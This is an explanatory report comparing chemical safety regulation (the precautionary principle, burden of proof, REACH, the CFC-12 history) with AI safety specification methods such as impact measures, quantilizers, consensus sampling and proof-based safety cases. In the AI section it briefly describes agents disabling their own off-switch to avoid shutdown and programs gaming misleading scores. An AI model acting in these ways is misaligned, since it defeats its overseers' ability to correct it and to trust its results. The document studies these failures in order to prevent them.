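The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by intended use rather than by structure or persistence. It covers any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes, unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty also lists named chemicals, mainly to establish what companies must declare and inspectors check, but using an unlisted poison as a weapon is still illegal.

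A chemist therefore cannot evade the convention by inventing a nerve agent that is not on its lists. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, they violated the convention even though governments did not add that group of chemicals to the lists until 2019. Chlorine has never been listed, because industry needs it in enormous quantities, but releasing it over a town is just as illegal.

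The same definition does not cover accidents. General Motors wanted to cool food, and Grünenthal wanted to sell a safe sedative. An inspector who knew their intentions and compared the quantities with the stated use would have found no violation. In Wentworth's scenario, the user who asks for a fusion generator wants only electricity. An instruction to an AI system not to design weapons would block a request for a bomb, even one of a kind nobody has named, but it would allow a generator that somebody could later convert into a weapon.

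## Precaution and the burden of proof

Hazard classes let regulators act before anyone knows what damage a substance will do, but only if it has one of the properties that define a class. Under the more general *precautionary principle*, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective action. Governments have written it into many environmental treaties. Critics think it either adds nothing or makes every decision impossible.

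### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle developed in West Germany in the 1970s, when scientists and officials suspected that air pollution was killing forests but could not prove it. According to the EEA, the German version combined early action with research to detect hazards, and required costs to be proportionate to the likely benefits.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They may still decline to act for other reasons, such as cost.

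A meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others produced a stronger version in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives their full statement, which calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The statement does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

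Ministers from the countries around the North Sea had agreed on a different trigger in 1990. They promised to avoid potentially damaging effects of substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to accumulate in living things, even without evidence of a causal link. A regulator could apply that rule to a harm nobody has thought of, because the trigger is a set of properties rather than a suspected effect. The rule still would not have covered CFC-12, for the same reason that CFC-12 falls outside the EU's PBT class.

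### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly than toxicologists do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out the usual terms. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, as an insurer can with house fires. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

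Until 1974, regulators were ignorant of the risk that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, because nobody had listed ozone loss as a possible outcome. After Molina and Rowland published their prediction that year, regulators faced uncertainty, because they knew what might happen but not how likely it was.

The EEA distinguishes ignorance across a whole society from *institutional ignorance*, where somebody has the relevant information but the people making the decision do not. MTBE, a petrol additive that replaced lead, is an example of institutional ignorance. The experts who assessed it knew about engines, combustion and air pollution. Their assessment essentially disregarded what other people already knew, which was that MTBE persists in water and makes it taste and smell bad. Underground tanks at petrol stations also leaked more than regulators had assumed.

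An unlisted harm can therefore fall under institutional ignorance, like the missing ozone condition in Refgen's specification, or under ignorance shared by everyone, like ozone loss in 1930. The Rio principle addresses uncertainty about a threat, so it helps with neither kind of ignorance until somebody raises the threat.

It can be worth acting on evidence of harm before the cause is proven. In 1854 cholera killed about 500 people in ten days in one part of London. The physician John Snow traced the deaths to a water pump in Broad Street and asked the authorities to remove its handle, which they did the next day. Most medical experts rejected his theory that water spread the disease, and Robert Koch did not announce his discovery of the bacterium until 1884. Removing the handle was still reasonable, because if Snow had been wrong, the residents would only have had to fetch their water from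 somewhere else.

### Sunstein's objection

Wrongly allowing something and wrongly restricting it are often both dangerous. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, which he thinks no reasonable person could oppose. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible danger to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation also creates possible risks, so the strong version forbids both regulating and not regulating.

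One of Sunstein's examples is a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100. But the cost would leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. By one disputed estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, which would mean almost 30 deaths a year from the new limit. Some households might also switch to private wells containing more arsenic. Since people could die whether the limit is adopted or rejected, a person determined to avoid every possible death would have to rule out both options.

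Sunstein suggests that the precautionary principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, trust nature too much, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

The economist Alan Randall replied that Sunstein assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the dangers of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle require a serious threat. Sunstein also quotes the Wingspread statement without the word "fully" and omits its final call for a review of all the alternatives, including doing nothing. Anyone who carried out that review would have to consider the dangers of regulating. But the statement gives no rule for weighing those dangers, so Sunstein's objection still has some force.

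### The refrigerant decision of 1930

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Applied strictly to refrigeration in 1930, it would have banned CFC-12, because nobody could rule out a hidden danger in a gas so new, and methyl chloride, because it had killed people in their homes. It would also have forbidden giving up refrigerators, because more food would have spoiled.

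The Rio version of the precautionary principle, extended to cover human health, would have clearly favored CFC-12, which was the wrong choice for the ozone layer. The only serious threats anyone could name came from the older refrigerants, so a regulator would have had good reason to hurry CFC-12 onto the market.

A review of alternatives might have helped a little. Engineers could have asked, for instance, whether to keep the old gases and move the machinery outdoors. But they would have been comparing a known cost with a danger that no one had described.

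### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule. One candidate is *maximin*, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is *minimax regret*, under which they work out how far each option could fall short of the best choice available in the same circumstances, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

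The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example in which these rules disagree. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will work, some think the lake will recover by itself, and others think it will die either way. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to animals.

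| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

People who agree that they should be careful can still disagree about what to do, because doing nothing is the best choice under maximin, while the treatment is the best choice under minimax regret.

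Maximin can also be absurdly timid, since it would give up a large and nearly certain gain to avoid a slightly worse outcome that almost never happens. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet conditions adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
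- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic, so a merely imaginable disaster does not count.

The choice of a refrigerant in 1930 fails this test. No one yet saw ozone loss as a realistic threat, and people cared a great deal about gaining a refrigerator that would not poison them. CFC aerosol sprays in 1975 come much closer to passing it. Scientists had published a mechanism for ozone loss, no one could give reliable odds, the possible damage was global, and most people could accept a different deodorant.

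Gardiner holds that his rule matches people's judgements in the clearest cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a collection of practices used in navigation matches those judgements better than any one rule does.

### Steel's test of consistency

The philosopher Daniel Steel lets the precautionary principle vary with the case. Each version must specify a harm, how much evidence of that harm is enough to justify acting, and what precaution to take. As the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains, he also requires *proportionality*, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that a version must not recommend a precaution and also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring cheaper precautions among those the version can consistently recommend.

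To find a suitable version of the precautionary principle, a regulator chooses a safety target and then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. Suppose a regulator in 1930 wanted no deaths from refrigerants and tried the lowest standard, a bare possibility of harm. This would forbid CFC-12, but banning it would leave methyl chloride in kitchens, which the same standard also forbids, so this version fails. If the regulator instead required recorded deaths or a known mechanism of harm, the rule would count against methyl chloride and allow CFC-12. From 1974 it would have counted against CFCs as well, and an efficient regulator would have started with aerosol sprays, since substitutes for those were cheap.

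Gardiner and Steel both answer the objection that precaution leads to paralysis by requiring some evidence of a particular danger, so both of their rules would have allowed CFC-12 in 1930.

### Who has to prove what

Precaution concerns how much evidence is enough to act on, while the *burden of proof* determines who has to supply the evidence and who loses if there is none. A government can set the two separately. It could require companies to demonstrate safety but accept very little evidence, or it could leave the burden on regulators but let them act on a slight suspicion. Nobody can prove with certainty that a product is safe, so a law that puts the burden on companies also has to specify how much evidence is enough.

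The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that who bears the burden of proof affects what people find out. A company has a reason to test its product if it must show that the product is safe, but it may prefer not to learn about harms if it can keep selling until somebody else proves them.

But moving the burden does not create a test. Let p be the probability that a substance has a certain harm, and d the probability that the required tests would reveal that harm if it were there. If the substance passes,

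probability of harm after a pass = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a design causes a particular harm, and that the tests would detect the harm 90 per cent of the time if it were present. If the design passes, the chance that it causes the harm falls to about 0.1 per cent. If no test covers the harm, the chance stays at 1 per cent, regardless of who paid for the tests.

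Putting the burden of proof on companies can still help by delaying sales, which gives evidence of harm time to appear. Frances Kelsey could hold thalidomide back without proving it dangerous, because the manufacturer had to satisfy her before it could sell the drug. This protection depended on other countries using the drug first, which revealed the harm.

### American law before and after 2016

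The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left most of the burden of proof with the government. It allowed about 62,000 chemicals to stay on the market without review. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before production and hand over any safety data it had, but did not have to run tests. If the EPA failed to act in time, production could start. To order tests, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. This was difficult to show without the data the tests would provide.

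The US Toxic Substances Control Act had poor results. In 1984 the US National Research Council found that 78 per cent of the industrial chemicals produced in the largest amounts lacked even minimal toxicity data, according to the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*. In 1991 a court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. The act did work for CFCs in aerosol sprays, which the EPA banned in the late 1970s based on a prediction.

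Congress amended the act in 2016. The EPA must now decide on each new chemical before anyone makes it. If it has too little information to judge, it has to restrict the chemical or keep it off the market until it knows more. It can also order tests more easily, and it no longer has to find the least burdensome rule. New chemicals still don't have to pass a standard set of tests.

### "No data, no market" and positive lists

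REACH, the EU's chemicals law, puts the burden of proof on companies. Anyone who makes or imports 1 tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply data, and the required tests increase with the tonnage. At 1 tonne, they include toxicity tests on water fleas and algae. A full study of harm to developing embryos becomes standard only at 100 tonnes.

Shifting the burden of proof under REACH lengthens the list of required tests and makes companies pay for them, but safety still depends on what is on the list. Companies had registered 6PPD under REACH years before chemists discovered that its breakdown product kills coho salmon, and the standard requirements would not have made them test that breakdown product on coho.

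A negative list forbids only the substances on it, so a manufacturer can escape a ban by slightly changing the molecule, as happened with PFAS. A *positive list* prevents this by permitting only listed substances, which makes the altered molecule illegal until somebody approves it. The EU uses positive lists for food additives and for the ingredients of plastics that touch food.

Approval still depends on the tests known at the time. Europeans ate the white colouring titanium dioxide for decades while it was on the EU's list of approved food additives. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority could no longer rule out that it damages DNA, and the EU removed it from the list the following year without needing proof that it had harmed people.

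| Rule | If there is no evidence either way | Harm for which no test exists |
|---|---|---|
| US law, 1976 | The chemical goes on sale | Missed |
| US law, since 2016 | The EPA must restrict a new chemical | Missed unless an assessor suspects it |
| REACH | The company may not sell it above 1 tonne | Missed once the required data are in |
| Positive list | The substance stays illegal | Avoided until approval, then missed |

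### REACH in practice

The EU's auditors found that the "no data, no market" principle had remained largely theoretical for PFAS. The burden of proof also shifts back to the authorities once a substance is on sale, because they must show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it.

That second stage is slow. In April 2022 the European Commission published a list of 22 substances and groups that it meant to restrict quickly. Tsakalogianni (2026), in *Four years later*, reports that 14 of them are effectively frozen. The Commission has three months to move a proposal forward and has overrun that deadline by 13 to 47 months. The delays for six of the groups add up to 167 months, an average of more than two years each. Tsakalogianni links these delays to over 98,000 tonnes of pollution.

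Tsakalogianni works with the European Environmental Bureau, which campaigns for stricter rules, and the tonnage depends on how much each restriction would have prevented. The delays are harder to dispute, because the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that they amounted to maladministration. These substances all have known dangers, so more precaution about unknown harms would not have shortened the queue.

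### The "Late lessons" reports

Much of the case for precaution comes from history. For the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency chose 14 well-known hazards whose effects scientists by then understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. They included asbestos, benzene, overfishing and CFCs. The editors asked each contributor when the first credible warning came, what people did about it, what losses resulted, and what others could learn. Many contributors had taken part in the events, including Joe Farman, who reported the Antarctic ozone hole and wrote the chapter on CFCs.

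The editors drew twelve lessons, several of which apply to safety lists. Regulators should compare a product with its alternatives, check its claimed benefits as well as its risks, and look for blind spots in the scientific discipline that dominates the assessment. They should find out how people will really use it. PCBs, a group of industrial oils, were supposed to stay inside closed equipment, but they leaked, people dumped them illegally, and some got into food. Hospital radiation doses for the same examination could vary by a factor of 100.

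A lack of evidence of harm does not show that something is safe. During the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, the British government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence of harm, although nobody was collecting such evidence.

All 14 cases were hazards that people had wrongly thought harmless, so the volume could not show how often early warnings are mistaken. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution. The representatives pointed to a book with about 25, but after a closer look they thought even the best six were too weak to submit.

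### How many alarms were false?

The EEA returned to the question of false alarms in its second volume in 2013. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it involved actual regulation and later science showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more), that the suspected risk did not exist.

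Only four qualified:

- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned
- American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, from 1977
- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow irradiated food

The other 84 included real risks, which made up about a third of the original total, and cases where the science was still unsettled, which made up about another third. The rest were mostly alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where the critics had looked at only one of several dangers.

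The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign shows how sensible people can raise a false alarm. That January, a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. The government committed $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others feared that distributing it would then take too long.

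Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already published the method and the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt but thought the criteria could label a risk "real" when no one had demonstrated any harm. He complained, for example, that the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. He thought the study might have found few false alarms because its method could not detect them.

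The rule for unsettled cases raises a similar problem, because a needless restriction on a harmless chemical could remain classed as unsettled forever. Proving that a substance is harmless is so hard that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one in its category for probable non-carcinogens. The study also leaves out alarms that did damage without leading to regulation. For example, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the case did not count because no government had restricted the vaccine.

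Four out of 88 also doesn't measure how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 are complaints about regulation, not a sample of all precautionary decisions. A low rate wouldn't necessarily be good news either. If a precaution costs $1 million and the harm would cost $100 million, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1 per cent. A regulator who acts on many 2 per cent threats makes the right decision each time, even though about 98 per cent of those actions turn out to have been unnecessary.

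*In conclusion*, the European Environment Agency's closing chapter to the second volume, gives a better argument for tolerating false alarms. A government can cancel a precaution if the warning proves false, and society has lost some benefits for a time, but nobody can undo irreversible damage after a true warning is ignored. This argument holds for aerosol sprays but is weaker for medicines, or for refrigerators in 1930, because the deaths of people waiting for a safer product are also irreversible.

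### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem in controlling technology, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. A technology is easy to change early in its life, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs fit this pattern closely. In 1930 General Motors could have dropped CFC-12 at little cost to anyone outside the company. By 1974 whole industries had built their products around it. The European Environment Agency adds that a dominant product also holds back its replacements. CFCs, asbestos and PCBs were cheap because their makers did not pay for the damage, so alternatives had little chance to develop.

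Collingridge advised spending less effort on predicting harm and more on keeping decisions easy to reverse. The EEA similarly recommends supporting several technologies that serve the same purpose, so that people can give one up if it turns out badly.

### Staged release

One way to keep a decision reversible is to release a product in stages, checking for harm before exposing more people to it. Drug companies, for example, test a medicine on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds or thousands of patients, and keep collecting reports of harm after it reaches the market.

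The size of a stage determines how rare a harm it can detect. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. With 30,000 people the chance is 95 per cent. Even if a case occurs, doctors may not recognise it as an effect of the drug.

This method fails when harm is slow to appear. Suppose the use of a product doubles every three years. If harm appears three years after exposure, use will only have doubled by then, but if it takes thirty years, use will have grown about a thousandfold. Doctors gave DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed a rare cancer in their teens or twenties. A trial that followed the mothers for a few years would have missed these cancers.

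Other harms appear only at scale. A pilot of 10,000 refrigerators, each containing a kilogram of CFC-12, would have held 10 tonnes of the gas. Even if all of it had escaped and done as much damage per tonne as CFC-11, it would have destroyed about 0.03 per cent of the world's ozone over many decades. That is far too little to detect, so the pilot would have been judged a complete success.

Staging also fails when a small release cannot be reversed, because the first stage then amounts to a full release. Examples are an organism that spreads by itself and a design that people have copied.

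### Monitoring without a suspect

Open-ended monitoring means measuring the environment regularly without a particular harm in mind. Lovelock found CFC-11 this way, everywhere he took measurements. Such monitoring can detect unlisted harms, as long as they change something that somebody measures.

People also have to believe the measurements. The EEA reports that a satellite programme monitoring the ozone layer detected the loss over Antarctica before Farman's group announced it, but the analysts considered the readings suspect and set them aside. They had reason to be wary of odd results, because someone who tracks 1,000 unrelated quantities and investigates every change that would occur by chance one time in twenty can expect about 50 false leads.

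Researchers tend to study chemicals that others have already studied. The European Environment Agency describes a survey of nearly 120,000 articles that 78 environmental and toxicology journals published between 2000 and 2009. The ten most-studied substances were all metals, if arsenic counts as one, and most of the heavily studied chemicals had also been heavily studied in the previous century. More papers on lead may be useful, but they will not show what an unstudied chemical does.

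More data do not always settle a question. Years of research on falling bird populations around the Great Lakes suggested more and more possible causes. When harm takes years to appear, even a clear result can come too late for people already exposed. When the EU banned white asbestos in 1999, researchers expected past exposure to cause another 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

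## Ways to specify safety without listing every harm

AI researchers have tried to write safety rules that do not name every danger, and several of their methods resemble the tools of chemical regulators. An impact measure is like a hazard class, a quantilizer is like a positive list, and requiring a mathematical proof of safety is like placing the burden of proof on the manufacturer. One test of these methods is whether they would have led Midgley's team to reject CFC-12 in 1930, given only the chemistry known at the time.

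### Impact measures

An *impact measure* is a penalty on how much an action changes the world, whatever the kind of change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a room quickly with a vase in its path. If nobody has told it about vases, it walks straight through. A blanket rule against irreversible changes would save the vase, but it would also stop a robot from making an omelette, because that means breaking eggs. A penalty is more flexible, since a large enough reward can outweigh it:

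total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets how much that difference counts.

The choice of baseline affects how the agent behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

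Their measure of difference is *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented world with ten states, suppose the agent could still reach all ten if it did nothing. Pushing a box into a corner leaves only six reachable, so the penalty is 0.4, while pushing it the other way leaves nine, so the penalty is 0.1.

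*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue but must remain able to achieve. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a now, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

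R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is now the task reward and λ sets the level of caution. A robot that wrecks an expensive machine interferes with many goals at once, probably including whichever one its designers forgot to mention. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect in a small grid world. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal prevented many side effects in more complicated simulations.

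With λ above 1, the agent in the 2019 experiments was so cautious that it never completed its task, because finishing ended the episode and with it the ability to achieve anything else. The penalty also counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this so that an agent would not benefit from disabling its own off-switch. But a version that tracked what people can do would penalize the refrigerator for giving millions of households the ability to keep milk fresh.

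Delayed effects are harder for these measures to capture. Imagine a robot that people will shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch. Comparing disabling the switch now with waiting one step shows almost no difference, because the robot could still disable it after waiting. With the settings from the experiments, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250. The remedy is to simulate the future with and without the action over many steps. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which builds on the method, adjusts the weight of the penalty after each observed failure, but this helps only with harms that people notice quickly.

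To detect the harm from CFC-12, the simulation would have had to cover about half a century and include a reaction between chlorine and ozone. In any model Midgley could have used, adding CFC-12 would have changed the world only by a trace of inert gas, so the penalty would have been close to zero.

Relative reachability might have done better if its states had included "air with no CFC-12 in it". Releasing the gas would have made that state unreachable for generations, so the penalty would have applied even if nobody knew about the effect on ozone. But somebody would have had to decide to track the composition of the air. A measure that tracked everything in that much detail would also penalise ordinary activities such as ploughing a field.

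A limit on persistence requires much less knowledge, only an estimate of the substance's lifetime. Such a limit would have ruled out CFC-12, but no one in 1930 saw a reason to impose one.

### Whitelists and quantilizers

A *whitelist* names the only designs an AI system may choose or the only effects it may cause. Leaving something off it usually blocks something useful, rather than letting something harmful through as an omission from a list of prohibitions does. Turner and colleagues mention one such scheme but point out that designers may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints.

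In 1930, a whitelist of refrigerants already in use would have excluded CFC-12 along with every other new gas. A whitelist of permitted effects would probably have allowed it, because all refrigerants leaked a little and dispersed in the air, and the list would have had to permit that.

A *quantilizer* is less strict. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety research group. The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions an expert might take, weighted by how likely the expert is to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated performance, then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best.

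Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. (This Q has nothing to do with the Qᵢ above.) Discarding everything outside the top fraction q raises the probability of each remaining option by a factor of at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by the harm h(a), which is never negative, and adding up over all options gives

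expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected cost can rise at most 10-fold at q = 0.1 and 100-fold at q = 0.01. This bound holds for every harm at once, listed or not, and nobody has to know what h is. Unlike the best-of-N calculation, it does not depend on a bell curve. Taylor also proved that no other method performs better under the same limit.

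Limiting the increase in risk to a factor of 100 can still leave a high risk. If one chemical in 3,500 causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 guarantees only that the chance of choosing a disastrous one is at most 1 in 35. The chance is that high only if all the disastrous chemicals are among the top 1 per cent of performers.

The guarantee also fails if hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms in the average. Suppose half the trusted designs do 100 units of unnoticed good and the other half do 100 units of unnoticed harm, averaging zero. If the harmful half performs better, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution keeps any guarantee.

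Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In video pinball, for instance, a program could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Programs that simply maximised the score exploited the flaw in each game, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one of the three games.

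MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that each choice can make a harmful option up to 1/q times as likely, and these factors multiply over successive choices. If a harm requires ten particular choices in a row and the system makes each one with q = 0.1, the full sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. This is a problem for an agent that runs a long research project, but not for a tool that picks one molecule from a list.

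For a novel artifact, the main difficulty is choosing the trusted distribution. Carey's version of Taylor's proof shows that if a method can choose something the trusted distribution never would, its possible harm has no limit. A quantilizer therefore never makes such a choice. If Midgley had used the refrigerants on sale as his trusted distribution, the quantilizer would have kept recommending gases like methyl chloride. If he had used the gases his team might propose, CFC-12 would have ranked near the top. The bound on harm would still have held, but only as a multiple of the average harm of the team's proposals, and that average was enormous.

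*When to use quantilization* explains the underlying assumption through the example of a teacher, who may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. In the case of CFC-12, the experts made the mistake too. A generator such as Refgen could serve as the trusted distribution and give some probability to molecules nobody has made, but no one knows how much harm those molecules would do on average.

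Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use several models in place of one trusted source. The user assumes that at least s of the k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works like this:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a candidate from it.
2. Work out how likely each of the k models was to produce that candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
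4. If the candidate fails, try again, and give no answer after R failures.

Suppose two of three models give a candidate a probability of 0.001 and the third gives it 0.1. With s = 2, the algorithm accepts it about 3 per cent of the time, because the third model may favour it for a bad reason. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, for any definition of "unsafe". If that average is one in a million and R is 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

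The drawback is that the algorithm may produce no output when the models differ too much. With a limit of 100 rounds, it fails less than 1 per cent of the time if each round has a 5 per cent chance of success, but about 90 per cent of the time if the chance is 0.1 per cent. Kalai and colleagues warn that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little. Requiring agreement would not have stopped CFC-12, since any group of good chemists in 1930 would have approved it. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that result from many interactions combined, such as the ozone loss caused by millions of separate leaks and sprays.

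### Safety cases and proofs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer writes it, and a regulator or other reviewer looks for flaws in it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer without fixing the tests in advance, so a reviewer can object to a danger that no rule covers.

General Motors could have written a strong safety case for CFC-12. The main claim would have been that the gas was safe in homes, supported by the flammability tests and animal experiments. A good reviewer might have asked where leaked gas would go. The company would have answered that the gas would spread through the atmosphere until it was too dilute to matter, and in 1930 that answer would have satisfied nearly everyone.

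The Safeguarded AI programme relies on mathematical proof. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who devised the approach, outlines it in *A list of core AI safety problems*. People first build a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, with help from AI systems that are no smarter than humans. They then write a specification that defines what would count as a catastrophe and perhaps includes a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. A more powerful AI, confined to secure computers, searches for a plan and a proof that it meets the specification. A separate program checks the proof before anyone uses the plan.

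In symbols, the proof has to establish that

P_M(catastrophe | plan) ≤ ε for every model M in the set 𝓜

where ε is the highest acceptable probability and 𝓜 contains all the models of the world that people are not prepared to rule out. People need to understand only the models and the specification, which Dalrymple expects to be far simpler than the plan itself.

The approach combines ideas from several others. Like an impact measure, it penalises plans that push events away from the course they would take without powerful AI. It also gives plans no extra score for raising the probability of success above a reasonable level, such as 98 per cent, because an AI that maximised its probability of success could always gain a little by acquiring more power.

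Specifying the absence of catastrophe has an advantage over a list of tests. The specification can describe damage at the end of a harm pathway, such as a large number of extra deaths, and so cover every route that leads there, including ozone depletion, without naming any of them.

A proof of safety covers only what is in the model, so the model still has to include the route to harm. The best theory of the ozone layer in 1930 was Chapman's, which dealt only with oxygen. A computer using a model built on that theory could have produced a valid proof that CFC-12 was harmless to ozone.

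Dalrymple accepts that nobody will ever know enough to prove that a catastrophe cannot happen, so he asks for a limit on its probability. He wants the models to leave a lot open, especially how people will behave. People would also review the simulated consequences of plans to find safety properties they had forgotten to specify. One commenter doubted that a computer could check a model as large as one of the world. Dalrymple replied that the bounds on probability can be sound even when the model is too large to check state by state. If the bounds are too loose to justify confidence, the plan is not released, and people lose a benefit but suffer no disaster. He agreed that building a good enough framework for the models may be the hard part.

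These replies deal well with uncertainty about which model is right, but they help much less with ignorance. People could add a model to 𝓜 in which a new gas destroys ozone by some unknown reaction. CFC-12 would then fail, but so would every other new gas, since nobody could rule out an unknown reaction for them either. Without such a model, CFC-12 passes, and an observer would see no harm in the simulation.

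By 1973, though, the chlorine cycle had been described in print, and a model that included all the chemistry published by then would probably have ruled out a proof of safety.

Some catastrophes are also hard to define. Another commenter asked how a specification could rule out AI-generated propaganda that leaves people effectively insane, since that seems to require defining sound human judgement. Dalrymple answered that the penalty on changing the course of events would steer plans away from propaganda. The commenter was not convinced, because any useful plan changes people's lives in countless small ways, and it was unclear how the penalty would allow those changes but not the propaganda.

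### A precautionary case for AI without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply the precautionary principle to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own to pursue goals. They doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without enumerating every case, and compare the problem to writing a law with no loopholes. They would therefore restrict agency itself, in effect treating it as a hazard class, because many kinds of dangerous behaviour depend on it.

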